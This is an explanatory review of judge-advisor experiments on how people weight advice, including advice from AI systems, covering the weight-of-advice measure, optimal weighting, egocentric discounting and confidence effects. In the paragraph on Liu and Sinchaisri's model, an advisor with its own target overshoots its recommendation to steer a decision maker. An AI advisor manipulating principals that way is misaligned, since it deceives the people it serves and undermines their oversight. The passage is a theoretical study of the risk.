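# Judge-advisor experiments and how much decision makers defer to advice

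## How a judge-advisor experiment measures deference

A judge-advisor experiment is a laboratory method for measuring how far people follow advice. A participant, called the judge, answers a question, sees an advisor's answer, and then answers again. Researchers measure the advisor's influence by how far the second answer moves towards the advice. Psychologists have used this design since the mid-1990s, first with human advisors and more recently with algorithms and AI systems.

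Participants give their decision twice, before and after seeing the advice, because the final decision alone shows very little about how far they followed it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), a set of experiments on how people use a statistical model's predictions, explains the difficulty. Someone whose final prediction is close to the model's may have started far away and moved a long way towards it, or may have started close by and not moved at all. The model changed the person's prediction only in the first case, and an observer who doesn't know the initial prediction can't tell the two cases apart.

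The same difficulty arises in an AI organization, meaning a firm, agency or unit whose analysis and recommendations come mostly from AI systems. If the principal, the person or body whose job is to direct the organization, approves nearly every recommendation, they may have thought each one through and agreed, or they may have stopped contributing any judgment. The list of approvals looks the same either way.

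### One trial, step by step

Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the design to fill a gap between two lines of research. Treffenstädt (2017) explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that psychologists who studied group decisions mostly looked at groups of equals, while those who studied individual decisions left other people out. Neither approach fits advice, where several people contribute opinions but one of them makes the decision and is responsible for it.

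In a typical trial, the experimenter shows the judge a list of a backpack's features and asks for its price. The judge commits to an initial estimate, say $100, and then sees the advisor's estimate of $150 on the screen. The judge may keep the first answer, take the advisor's, or enter anything else, and in this case settles on a final estimate of $120. The experimenter then moves on to the next backpack, usually without any discussion between the judge and advisor. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists backpack prices among the tasks used in this literature, along with the year the Suez Canal opened, the average salary of business school graduates, and a stranger's weight guessed from a photograph.

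The judge makes an estimate before seeing the advice because otherwise there would be no uninfluenced opinion to measure from. Seeing the advice first would also change the judge's behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) includes several experiments in which judges who had formed no estimate of their own ended up closer to the advice than judges who had.

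Kämmer and colleagues reviewed 143 empirical studies from 2006 to 2020 and described the usual laboratory set-up. The judges are mostly students or other laypeople, acting as private individuals. They receive advice they didn't ask for from an anonymous stranger with whom they have no past or future relationship. The whole decision takes minutes, and the stake is often a small payment for accuracy.

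Treffenstädt points out that these studies often have no live advisor. In many of them, the advice is computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier experiment whose participants did not know their answers would be used as advice. The method is powerful because the experimenter controls the advice. An experimenter can show two groups of judges the same number, tell one group that it came from an expert and the other that it came from a novice, and attribute any difference in how far the groups move toward it to the label. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* to compare advice from human experts, algorithms and systems that combine an algorithm with human oversight.

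To get that control, the experiment reduces advice to a single number with no reasons attached. *Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014) cites a list of five kinds of advice: a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, neutral information about the options, help with how to decide, and moral support. The standard trial covers only a narrow version of the first. An AI system that recommends closing a factory will normally supply several pages of argument too, and the standard trial does not show what effect those pages would have.

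Some recent experiments come closer to the setting of an AI organization. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played a "City Manager Game". In each round they made a forecast about a municipal task, received numerical advice labeled as coming from enterprise AI, personal AI or a human expert, and then submitted a final forecast. When two AI recommendations appeared together, participants gave roughly a third of the total weight to their own initial judgment.

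### The weight of advice

The standard measure, which Treffenstädt traces to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer, divides the distance the judge moved by the distance the judge could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

In the backpack example, the judge moved the estimate 20 of the 50 dollars toward the advice, so the weight is 20/50 = 0.4. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. The formula also works when the advice is lower than the initial estimate, because both differences are then negative and the signs cancel.

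The same formula can be rearranged to give the final estimate as a weighted average of the initial estimate and the advice. In this example, a weight of 0.4 on the advice leaves 0.6 for the judge's own initial estimate, so the final estimate is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 150 = 120. Across the literature, the average weight on advice is only about 0.3, according to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022).

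Measuring how far a judge moves toward the advice requires a numerical answer. When the question is which of two candidates to hire, researchers usually count how often the final choice matches the advice instead. Treffenstädt notes that this is a coarse measure unless the judge makes many decisions. It also brings back the original problem, because in some of those matches the judge would have chosen the same option anyway. Much of a principal's work is approving or rejecting proposals, which is a choice task, so the finer numerical measure doesn't apply to it directly.

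### How much weight advice deserves

Whether a weight of 0.4 on advice is too low or too high depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor are. Under simple assumptions, one can calculate the right weight exactly.

Suppose the judge's initial estimate equals the truth plus a random error with variance J, and the advice equals the truth plus a random error with variance A. (The variance is the average squared error.) Neither party tends to be too high or too low, and their errors have nothing to do with each other. If the judge gives the advice a weight w, the final estimate contains a share 1 − w of the judge's error and a share w of the advisor's. Because the errors are independent, the variance of the mixture is

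(1 − w)² J + w² A

The judge wants the w that makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(1 − w)J + 2wA = 0, and therefore

w = J / (J + A)

The best weight on the advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the judge's and advisor's error variances. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, which is a plain average. If the advisor's typical error is half the judge's, the judge's error variance is four times the advisor's, because variances are squares, and the best weight is 4/5 = 0.8. If the advisor's typical error is twice the judge's, the best weight is still 0.2. The best weight is never exactly 0 or 1 as long as both parties' errors are finite and neither party is perfect.

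Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, arrive at the same formula by a slightly different route, then address the objection that no judge knows these variances. In earlier theoretical work, Soll and Larrick had compared two cruder strategies, averaging the two estimates or choosing the one that seems better, and mostly favoured averaging. Bednarik and Schultze asked whether a judge who tries to weight the advice by its accuracy, but misjudges that accuracy, would still do better than one who just averages.

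To find out, they let the judge misperceive the ratio between the two variances by some factor. In one case, the judge believes the ratio is three times as favourable to the judge as it really is. The table uses their formulas to give the error variance of the final estimate in that case and under a few simple strategies, with the judge's unaided variance set at 100.

| What the judge does | Advisor equally accurate | Advisor's typical error half the judge's |
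|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 100 | 100 |
| Gives it a weight of 0.3 | 58 | 51 |
| Averages (0.5) | 50 | 31 |
| Weights by accuracy, but overrates own side threefold | 63 | 27 |
| Adopts the advice (1) | 100 | 25 |
| Uses the best possible weight | 50 | 20 |

With an equal advisor, the conceited judge in the fourth row would have done better to average. With a clearly superior advisor, the same conceit still beats averaging. This is the general pattern that Bednarik and Schultze found. Averaging wins when the difference in ability is small or hard to detect, and weighting wins once the difference is at least moderate, even if the judge gets its size quite wrong. Choosing the supposedly better estimate wins only in rare cases, where the gap is large and the judge spots who is better but badly underestimates by how much. (The right-hand column happens to contain one of these, though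 the margin is thin.)

The second row uses a weight of 0.3, which is about what people give advice in practice. With an equally accurate advisor, this weight removes 42% of the error variance, close to the 50% that was possible, but with the better advisor it removes 49% when 80% was possible. A low weight therefore sacrifices more accuracy as the advisor becomes more accurate than the judge. A principal whose AI systems are much more accurate would lose a lot by giving their advice the weight that laboratory judges give an anonymous peer's.

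That conclusion assumes that the judge's and advisor's errors are independent and unbiased, and both assumptions are doubtful in an AI organization. If the advisor's typical error is half the judge's, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same minimization gives an optimal weight on the advice of exactly 1. The judge's own estimate then adds nothing, because the advice already contains any useful information in it. A principal who forms an "initial" view by reading briefings from the same AI systems that will later make the recommendation may well be in this position. Bednarik and Schultze leave out bias for simplicity and name it as the next thing to add. Random errors tend to cancel out over many decisions, but an advisor with a consistent bias pushes every decision in the same direction.

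The benchmark also assumes that the advice is the advisor's best estimate of the truth. In the theoretical half of their paper, Liu and Sinchaisri drop that assumption and ask what an advisor would recommend if it had a target for the final decision and knew how the decision maker combines opinions. In the simplest version, where the decision maker consults nobody else, the advisor should overshoot the target. Suppose an advisor wants the backpack judge to end up at $120, and knows that the judge starts at $100 and gives advice a weight of 0.4. The advisor should recommend $150, because the judge will move 40% of the way there and end up at $120. This is a model, not an observation of real advisors, and it requires the judge to give more extreme numbers the same weight. But it implies that an advisor can have a lot of influence even when the weight of advice is low.

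### What the number leaves out

The measure has some arithmetic weaknesses. When the advice equals the initial estimate, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. When the two are close, the weight can be extreme. For example, a judge who starts at 100, hears 101 and ends at 103 gets a weight of 3. Judges also sometimes move away from advice, perhaps because they distrust its source, and this makes the weight negative. If the backpack judge had responded to the $150 advice by lowering the estimate to $90, the weight would be −0.2.

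Researchers commonly change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, warn that this can distort the average. It also gives the same score to a judge who moves away from the advice and one who ignores it, which hides a difference that matters to anyone interested in distrust.

Rosbach and colleagues ran into these problems when they asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate. One of their measures was an alternative ratio, which divides the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. It always lies between 0 and 1, and for the original backpack trial it again gives 0.4. But because it uses absolute distances,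 it doesn't show whether the judge moved toward the advice or away from it. The judge who moves away from the advice, to $90, gets 10/(60 + 10), or about 0.14, which looks like mild deference.

Their other method was regression, which uses all the trials together to find the pair of weights, one on the initial estimate and one on the advice, that best predicts the final estimates. Unlike a ratio computed for each trial, regression can handle trials in which the initial estimate and the advice coincide. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) proposes a version that combines data from many people. Among the pathologists, the AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight as their own first one. The two-week gap makes this result somewhat harder to interpret, since an expert who would have scored the same image differently on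 a second look shows movement even if the AI had no effect. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that when judge and advisor draw on the same information, their estimates rise and fall together, which makes it hard for regression to separate their effects on the final answer.

None of these methods measures whether the movement improved the estimate. Rosbach and colleagues addressed this by counting the cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a clinical threshold, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. These cases made up about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, even though the AI improved accuracy overall.

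Averaging over trials can also hide differences in how people use advice. An average weight of 0.3 could equally come from people who each move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from a population in which seven out of ten ignore it and three out of ten adopt it completely. With an equally accurate, independent advisor, the first group's error variance falls to 58% of its original value, as in the table. The second group gains nothing on average, because each member either keeps their own estimate or replaces it with one of the same quality.

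Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalysed three earlier datasets and found that in each, many weights were exactly 0, many were exactly 1, and the rest were spread in between. Their model therefore splits the judge's response into two stages. In the first, the judge declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, each with some probability. Only a judge who compromises reaches the second stage and picks a weight between 0 and 1. The analyst can then test whether a factor such as the advisor's reputation changes the first stage, the second or both.

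The split changes the interpretation of some well-known results. One of the three datasets came from experiments in which people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In the reanalysis, this was because more of them adopted the algorithm's number outright, while those who compromised did not move noticeably further. Himmelstein and Budescu call the first stage a low-effort decision and the second a high-effort one. This is plausible, but the model uses people's estimates, not a record of how hard they thought. A person can also end up with a weight of exactly 0 after considering the advice carefully and rejecting it.

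Helmer, Ventura and colleagues fitted this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026. Compromise was the most frequent response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But studies and individuals differed a great deal, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised, so there is no single typical judge. A principal who moves every plan a little towards the AI's recommendation can have the same average weight of advice as one who accepts three in ten of the AI's plans unchanged and rejects the rest. It would be sensible to worry about them for different reasons.

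The last gap is that the weight of advice doesn't capture how advice that agrees with the judge can increase the judge's confidence. Suppose the judge estimates the backpack's price at $100, feels 90% sure that the true price is between $80 and $120, and then hears an advisor say $101. The final estimate stays at $100, so the weight of advice is 0, but the judge may now feel 90% sure that the price is between $90 and $110.

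Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, measured confidence as well as estimates by asking judges for a best guess and for the probabilities they gave to all the possible answers. When a high-quality advisor largely agreed with them, people barely changed their estimates but became significantly more confident. Some of this added confidence is reasonable, because a second, independent and equally accurate opinion halves the error variance, so a range of plus or minus $20 should shrink to about plus or minus $14. But most people's ranges are too narrow to begin with, and agreement narrows them further. Soll and colleagues conclude that people take more advice than the usual measure shows, and that some of this extra advice-taking worsens their overconfidence.

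An experiment's design can easily hide this effect. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), an experiment on yes-or-no decisions with a machine learning model as the advisor, participants saw the model's advice only when it contradicted them. In a trial run with ten students, nobody had changed a decision after learning that the model agreed, so showing agreement seemed redundant. Leaving it out is reasonable for counting changed decisions, but it excludes the trials in which, judging by Soll and colleagues' results, participants would have become more confident in their original decisions.

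## Why people give advice less weight than it deserves

Psychologists call the habit of leaning too heavily on one's own answer egocentric discounting. A judge does this when they give advice less weight than its accuracy, compared with their own, would justify. Under the previous section's assumptions, the best weight is J / (J + A), so any lower weight counts as egocentric discounting.

The weight alone therefore doesn't show whether a judge is discounting advice. If the judge's typical error is half the advisor's, the advice deserves a weight of only 0.2, and a judge who gives it that weight is right to rely mostly on their own estimate. If the advisor's typical error is half the judge's, the advice deserves 0.8, so a judge who gives it 0.6 is discounting it, even though they moved more than halfway toward it.

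Most people in these experiments discount advice, but they aren't so stubborn that they ignore it however good the advisor is and however little they know themselves. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them another student's estimate for each one, and paid a bonus for accurate final answers. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5, although the advisors' estimates were slightly better than their own (off by about 50 years on average, against 56). Still, moving toward the advice cut the students' average error to 45 years. The half of the group whose initial estimates were worse gave the advice more weight, 0.33 against 0.20 for the better half.

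Yaniv then used the correct answers to calculate the best weight for the advice on each trial. These weights averaged 0.44, 0.17 more than the students gave. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the students' errors by only another 3 to 6%, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. So people can discount a peer's advice quite consistently and lose very little accuracy.

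### The average across 129 datasets

The previous section used 0.3 as the typical weight of advice, which is a conventional figure from earlier research. Bailey and colleagues cite it in the introduction to their meta-analysis, but their own pooled average was higher, at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). They combined 346 measurements from 129 independent datasets in 53 articles, covering 17,296 people.

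The true average may be lower than 0.39. When journals publish studies regardless of their results, small and imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the average. Here, too few imprecise studies had low weights, and a standard correction added eight hypothetical ones to restore the balance. This asymmetry can have other causes, especially when studies differ as much as these do, but Bailey and colleagues could not rule out publication bias. Recording movement away from advice as 0 also raises averages.

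Sampling error accounted for only 0.16% of the variation between the 346 results. About 57% came from differences between conditions within the same study, and 43% from differences between studies. The average of 0.39 is therefore a poor guide to what people will do in any particular setting.

Of the features that Bailey and colleagues tested together, only the description of the advisor made a distinct difference to the overall weight people gave advice. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a low-quality advisor, 37% when it was neutral, such as "another participant", and 48% when it suggested a high-quality one. Correcting for missing studies changed these estimates to 29%, 36% and 41%, though separate tests within each group found no significant bias.

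A weight of 50% is right only when the advisor is as accurate as the judge. Bailey and colleagues compare these figures with a rational weight of 50%, which makes people seem to treat good advisors almost correctly. An advisor whose typical error is one and a half times the judge's deserves about 31%, so the 32% that people give to low-quality advisors might involve no discounting at all. People may well discount experts more than equals, even though they give experts more weight. If an expert's advice deserves 80%, a judge who gives it 48% falls 32 points short, compared with 13 points for a judge who gives 37% to an equal.

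The meta-analysis can't settle this, because Bailey and colleagues could code the actual accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the results, so they left it out of their main regression. They nevertheless state in their discussion that perceived accuracy, and not actual accuracy, uniquely predicted how much people used advice. A regression without actual accuracy can't support that comparison.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether people distinguish low-quality advisors from neutral ones. In the regression, describing an advisor as low-quality rather than neutral reduced the weight of advice by five points (p = 0.037). In the discussion, however, Bailey and colleagues write that the two did not differ. They suggest that people treat average advisors much like poor ones because the risk of bad advice matters more to them than the chance of good advice. The regression result, which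 rests on only 38 results for low-quality advisors, is weak evidence that people tell the two apart, and it does not support the claim that they don't.

When the advisor's description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts and ratings of a service. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people see agreement as the standard for matters of opinion, or that they feel less sure of their own answers. The second category includes both forecasts that can eventually be checked and ratings that can't. On a pure matter of opinion there is no error to minimize, so there is no correct weight to compare with the 55%. Much of a principal's work consists of forecasts and evaluations, so the usual finding that people resist advice may apply less to that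 work than to trivia questions.

Bailey and colleagues found no effect of age, gender or culture on how much weight people give advice. The age result applies mainly to adults under 65, because only two studies included participants under 18 and only one included older adults. In that study, which asked about rental prices, people with an average age of 72 gave advice a weight of 0.58, and students gave it 0.43. Samples with more women did not give advice more weight, and the weight did not vary with how individualistic a country is.

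### China and Germany

A later experiment did find a difference between countries. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) starts from a flaw in the only earlier published comparison of advice taking between cultures. In that study, Mercier and colleagues found that Japanese students followed advice more than French students did. But the questions, such as what year Marilyn Monroe died, were probably harder for the Japanese students, and people take more advice on hard questions.

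Schultze and Chen designed a task that needs no local knowledge. The judge plays a meteorologist who estimates a region's annual rainfall from several imperfect measurements. A simulated advisor has separate measurements of the same quality, and the judge knows how many. If both average their measurements, the right weight on the advice is the advisor's share of all the measurements, so it is 50% when each has three.

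In their second study, 149 German and 142 Chinese students each estimated the rainfall of 12 regions. Judges and advisors had equally good information on average, so judges should have given the advice an average weight of 0.50. The Chinese students gave it 0.44 and the Germans 0.37. The most common response was to average the two estimates in the Chinese sample and to ignore the advice in the German one.

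Neither group responded enough to the quality of the advice. When the advisor had six measurements instead of three, the students should have given the advice about 17 percentage points more weight. The German students gave it about 9 points more and the Chinese students about 5.

This result is compatible with the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, which found no effect of culture. Schultze and Chen point out that average weights range from under 20% to almost 80% in published German studies, and from 24% to 65% in Chinese ones. That much variation could easily hide a seven-point difference between countries, so the meta-analysis is poor evidence that culture has no effect. However, Schultze and Chen compared only two countries and did not preregister their study. The Chinese students were also about five years younger on average. Schultze and Chen chose the countries for their difference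 in individualism, but they acknowledge that the cause could be something else, such as greater German discomfort with ambiguity. The evidence that both groups discounted advice is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why one group discounted it more.

### Better access to one's own reasons

Yaniv proposes that judges discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but not for the advisor's. A student who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 can recall the half-remembered facts that led to that guess, but doesn't know why the advisor said 1830. If people weight each opinion by the evidence they can recall for it, they will favour their own even when the two are equally good.

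This explanation predicts that people who know more will discount advice more, since they have more evidence to recall. Yaniv counts it as support that the better half of the group gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the worse half gave it 0.33. But more accurate judges should give advice less weight anyway, so a group that weighted advice perfectly would show the same pattern even if its members had no special access to their own reasons.

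A better test is to make the basis of both opinions equally visible. The rainfall task comes close, because the judge knows how many measurements each estimate is based on, that the measurements are equally precise, and that the simulated advisor uses them as the average participant would. In their first study, with 83 German students, Schultze and Chen found an average weight on advice of 0.44 when both sides had the same number of measurements. That is closer to 0.50 than most experiments get, so hidden reasons may explain part of ordinary discounting, though some discounting remained even when very little was hidden.

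If people discount advice because it comes without reasons, they should discount it much less when it comes with a full argument, whether or not the argument is good. This matters for AI advice because an AI system can supply any number of reasons. The rainfall study doesn't test whether arguments reduce discounting, since its advisor gave a count of measurements and no argument.

### Anchoring on the first answer

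Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust too little. Judges in these experiments always have such a number, since they have just written down their own estimate. On this account, they would adjust just as little from a starting number that someone else had supplied.

One way to test for anchoring is to remove the judge's first estimate. In several experiments mentioned in the previous section, judges who had formed no estimate of their own ended up closer to the advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) propose that judges without an opinion consider all the opinions available and look for the middle of the set. But a judge who never made an estimate has no anchor, no reasons to recall and no position to defend, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

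Some trials in Schultze and Chen's first study isolate anchoring better. In these trials, judges had no measurements and had to enter a blind guess between 1 and 5,000 millimetres. If the advisor had at least one measurement, judges should have given the advice a weight of 1, but they gave it 0.89 on average, as if their own guess still held some information. Carelessness may explain part of this shortfall, because the researchers capped weights at 1, so random slips could only lower the average.

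The study also included the reverse case, in which the judge had measurements and the advisor was guessing blindly. Judges should have ignored this advice, but they gave it a weight of 0.08. They therefore gave a worthless number roughly the same weight whether it was their own or the advisor's. People seem to blend in any number available to them, which closely resembles anchoring but does little to explain why they favour their own estimates.

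### An inflated view of one's own ability

People may discount advice because they think they are better than the advisor. Most people rate themselves above average on many skills, and a judge who sincerely but mistakenly believes they are more accurate has a sensible reason to give the advice little weight. If so, telling judges how their accuracy actually compares with the advisor's should stop them from discounting the advice.

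Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared this explanation with the one based on access to reasons, and concluded that neither adequately accounts for the extra weight people give their own opinions. People evidently know how to average, because participants did so when combining two other people's estimates. When revising their own estimates, however, they often ignored advice, even though they received identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgments in both cases.

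*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test, two preregistered experiments with 89 participants. On each trial, a cloud of dots appeared for half a second, with some dots moving in the same direction and the rest at random. The participant marked the direction and gave the probability that this answer was within 10 degrees of the truth. An advisor that participants knew was artificial then gave its own direction and confidence, the participant made a final decision, and the screen showed the correct direction.

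Each participant worked with seven advisors in turn, for 54 trials each. The researchers built the advisors from the participant's own record. One matched the participant in every respect, two were 20 percentage points more or less accurate, and two were equally accurate but 20 points more or less confident. Of the last two, one had confidence that tracked its accuracy very closely, and the other had confidence unrelated to its accuracy.

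To measure how well people used this advice, Zonca and colleagues built a Bayesian model, which updates prior knowledge with new evidence. The model calculated the most probable direction of the dots from both answers, both confidence ratings, and what earlier feedback had revealed about the participant and the advisor. The researchers could then compare the participant's final decision and weight of advice with the best possible ones given the same information.

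In the first experiment, with 46 people, advice raised average accuracy from 42% to 51%. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.36, although the advisors were on average as accurate as they were and so deserved about 0.5. The weight stayed below 0.5 even for the more accurate advisor. That advisor's help raised participants' accuracy by 16 points, but they would have gained another 6 by copying the advisor's answers.

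The decision makers overrated their own accuracy and their advisors' by about the same amount. On average they estimated 55% for themselves and 56% for the advisors, both about 10 points too high. They could also tell which advisor was better, and rated its accuracy about 10 points above their own, but they didn't act on this enough.

In the second experiment, 43 new participants saw a screen before each block showing their own accuracy and average confidence beside the advisor's, along with a graph of how well each side's confidence tracked its accuracy. They still received feedback after every trial. The average weight they gave advice was 0.35, practically the same as in the first experiment, and their use of advice was not significantly closer to the best possible. Seeing the information did reduce their overconfidence, so they had taken in at least some of it.

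The table gives the number of percentage points by which participants' final accuracy fell short of the model's.

| Advisor | Learned from feedback only | Also told both sides' record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points more accurate | 12 | 10 |
| Confidence a good guide to accuracy | 8 | 6 |
| Same as the participant | 4 | 4 |
| 20 points less confident | 4 | No significant gap |
| 20 points more confident | 3 (not significant) | No significant gap |
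| 20 points less accurate | 1 (not significant) | No significant gap |
| Confidence no guide to accuracy | 0 | No significant gap |

Overall, Zonca and colleagues put the unrealized accuracy gains at 13% on average, ranging from 2% to 28%. The losses were largest with the best advisors, as expected from the formula for the best weight.

Zonca and colleagues attribute the losses to two errors. Participants generally preferred their own judgment, so they gave advice too little weight from the start. They also gave better advisors more weight, but not as much more as they should have. The researchers compare this second error to anchoring. It resembles the students' error in the rainfall task, where they raised the weight of advice by only a third to a half of what the extra measurements justified.

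People also varied a lot in how well they used advice. The third who used it best improved their accuracy by 13 points on average. The third who used it worst gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisors and lost 4 with the least accurate one. People whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy tended to use advice worse, even after controlling for how accurate they were.

Nobody could do the Bayesian benchmark's calculations in their head on every trial, and Zonca and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out the mental effort involved. But their conclusion about discounting doesn't depend on the model, because an average weight of 0.35 is too low for advisors known to be as accurate as the participants on average. Watching moving dots is very different from running an organization, but the participants had better feedback than most principals will, since they learned the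 correct answer within seconds of every decision. If clear evidence of an advisor's quality didn't stop them from discounting its advice, a report on an AI system's track record may not be enough to make a principal use the system well.

One version of the access-to-reasons explanation is still possible. Participants saw the dots themselves but not the basis for the advisor's answer, so their own impression may have felt more real than a percentage on a screen.

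### Protection against advisors who may mislead

Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting advice may be a sensible habit that people bring into the laboratory, rather than a mistake, as the explanations so far assume. Advisors in ordinary life sometimes have their own interests, take less care than the person who must live with the decision, or mean something different by "fairly sure". In Jaquiery's computer simulations, agents evolved to discount advice under each of these conditions. A participant who has learned over a lifetime to be careful with advice won't drop the habit for a ten-minute experiment, especially since psychology experiments are well known for deceiving people.

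Jaquiery tested whether suspicion lowers the weight people give to advice. In one experiment, 17 people estimated the dates of events with help from two advisors, whose advice came from the same random process. Participants read that one advisor would give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. They rated each piece of advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive before making a final decision. When they rated advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the trusted advisor and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one.

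A second experiment, with 46 people, replaced the two individuals with two groups of advisors. When participants rated advice honest, they gave it a weight of 0.55 if it came from one group and 0.44 if it came from the other. The evidence for a difference fell just short of the threshold Jaquiery had set. Participants gave almost no weight (0.06) to advice they rated deceptive.

The samples are small, although the first experiment was a preregistered replication with the same result. Jaquiery reports that the effect was surprisingly hard to produce. In earlier attempts, participants paid little attention to who was advising them, and only an explicit warning made them suspicious.

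These results show that people discount advice more when someone warns them about the advisor, but not that suspicion causes discounting when there is no warning. Participants still discounted advice a fair amount when the advisor came with a guarantee of honesty. In the first experiment, their initial answers were off by about 19 years on average and the advice by about 8, so by the formula in the previous section the advice deserved a weight of roughly 0.85. They gave the advisor with the guarantee a weight of 0.67, counting only the advice they had already judged honest.

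Jaquiery can reply that the habit of discounting advice is too ingrained for a line of instructions to remove. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because discounting then counts as protection even when there is no threat. The results from the openly artificial advisors in the dots experiments are also hard for the theory to explain. Those advisors had no motives, and participants could check every answer they gave, yet the average weight on their advice was still about 0.35.

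Two further experiments by Jaquiery tested whether people discount advice because they don't know what an advisor's expressions of confidence mean. Neither found that familiarity with the advisor made a difference. Jaquiery describes the overall support for the protective account as mixed. A different objection, from the comments on Cognition and Culture's 2011 online seminar *Decision-making for a social world*, is that a general suspicion of advice would conflict with the assumption that normally makes conversation work, which is that speakers are trying to cooperate.

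Jaquiery also considers an experiment by Soll and Mannes in which judges favoured whichever number was labelled as their own initial estimate, even when the researchers had secretly swapped the estimate and the advice. This suggests that people follow a simple rule of trusting whatever they take to be their own opinion. The result counts against the access-to-reasons explanation, because the judge's reasons belonged to the other number, and it is hard to reconcile with anchoring on the number the judge first wrote down. It fits the protective account reasonably well, since a person's own mind is the only source with no motive to mislead them. But the rule protects judges only as long as they can tell which opinions are their own.

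Jaquiery concedes that the protective account can't explain how people treat several advisors at once. In some experiments, judges merged all the advice into a single outside opinion and gave it about the same weight however many advisors contributed. Caution might justify giving one stranger's estimate less weight than one's own, but ten independent strangers who agree should still get more weight than one.

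## How the advisor's confidence and expertise change the weight of advice

Judges usually can't observe an advisor's accuracy directly, so those who want to weight advice by accuracy have to rely on signs of it. In Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, labeling an advisor high-quality raised the average weight from 37% to 48%. The two signs researchers have studied most are how confident the advisor sounds and what the judge knows about the advisor's expertise.

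### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that an advisor who sounds more certain knows more. It often works, because people who know an answer tend to be surer of it than people who are guessing, so it is hard to tell whether judges who rely on it are being misled or using confidence sensibly.

In the early experiments, real advisors chose how confident to be, which made the effect of confidence hard to isolate. Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) found that more confident advisors had more influence. But *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) points out that the advisors' confidence happened to rise with their accuracy. The advisors also earned a reward when the judge was right, and both sides knew it. The judges therefore had good reason to listen to confident advisors. In a later experiment, Van Swol and Sniezek compared the advisor's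 confidence with four other possible influences: the advisor's accuracy, the judge's trust, any earlier relationship between the two, and the judge's power over the advisor's pay. Confidence had the largest effect, according to *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017), but the advisors again chose how confident to be.

A cleaner test compares two advisors who are right equally often and differ only in how sure they sound. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments of this kind. College students read forecasts from two fictional financial advisors, who each gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One advisor's probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks went the predicted way, and the other's were too extreme. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three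 experiments. According to Wake Forest University's announcement of the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two thirds would rather hire that advisor.

The students also thought the overconfident advisor knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions, although both advisors had made the same number. Students who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, preferred the overconfident advisor more strongly. This doesn't fit the idea that confidence sways only people who avoid thinking hard.

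The students' choice can be read more charitably. Sah and colleagues note that the two advisors always predicted the same direction and were right on 18 of 24 stocks, but the overconfident one always stated a confidence 15 percentage points higher. Suppose the moderate advisor always says 75% and the overconfident one always says 90%. On the 18 stocks that go the predicted way, 90% is closer to what happened. On the other six it is much further off, which makes the overconfident advisor slightly worse overall, with an average squared error of 0.21 against 0.19. But a student who compares the two stock by stock sees the overconfident advisor come closer three times out of four.

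Price and Stone's students also had no estimate of their own to revise, so their preference for an advisor doesn't show how far they would have moved toward the advice.

### What happens when the judge can check the advisor

Confidence can also backfire. Tenney and colleagues had people read eyewitness testimony and found that a proven error damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than a hesitant one's. The researchers concluded that people care about calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right, but assume it is good only until they have evidence about it.

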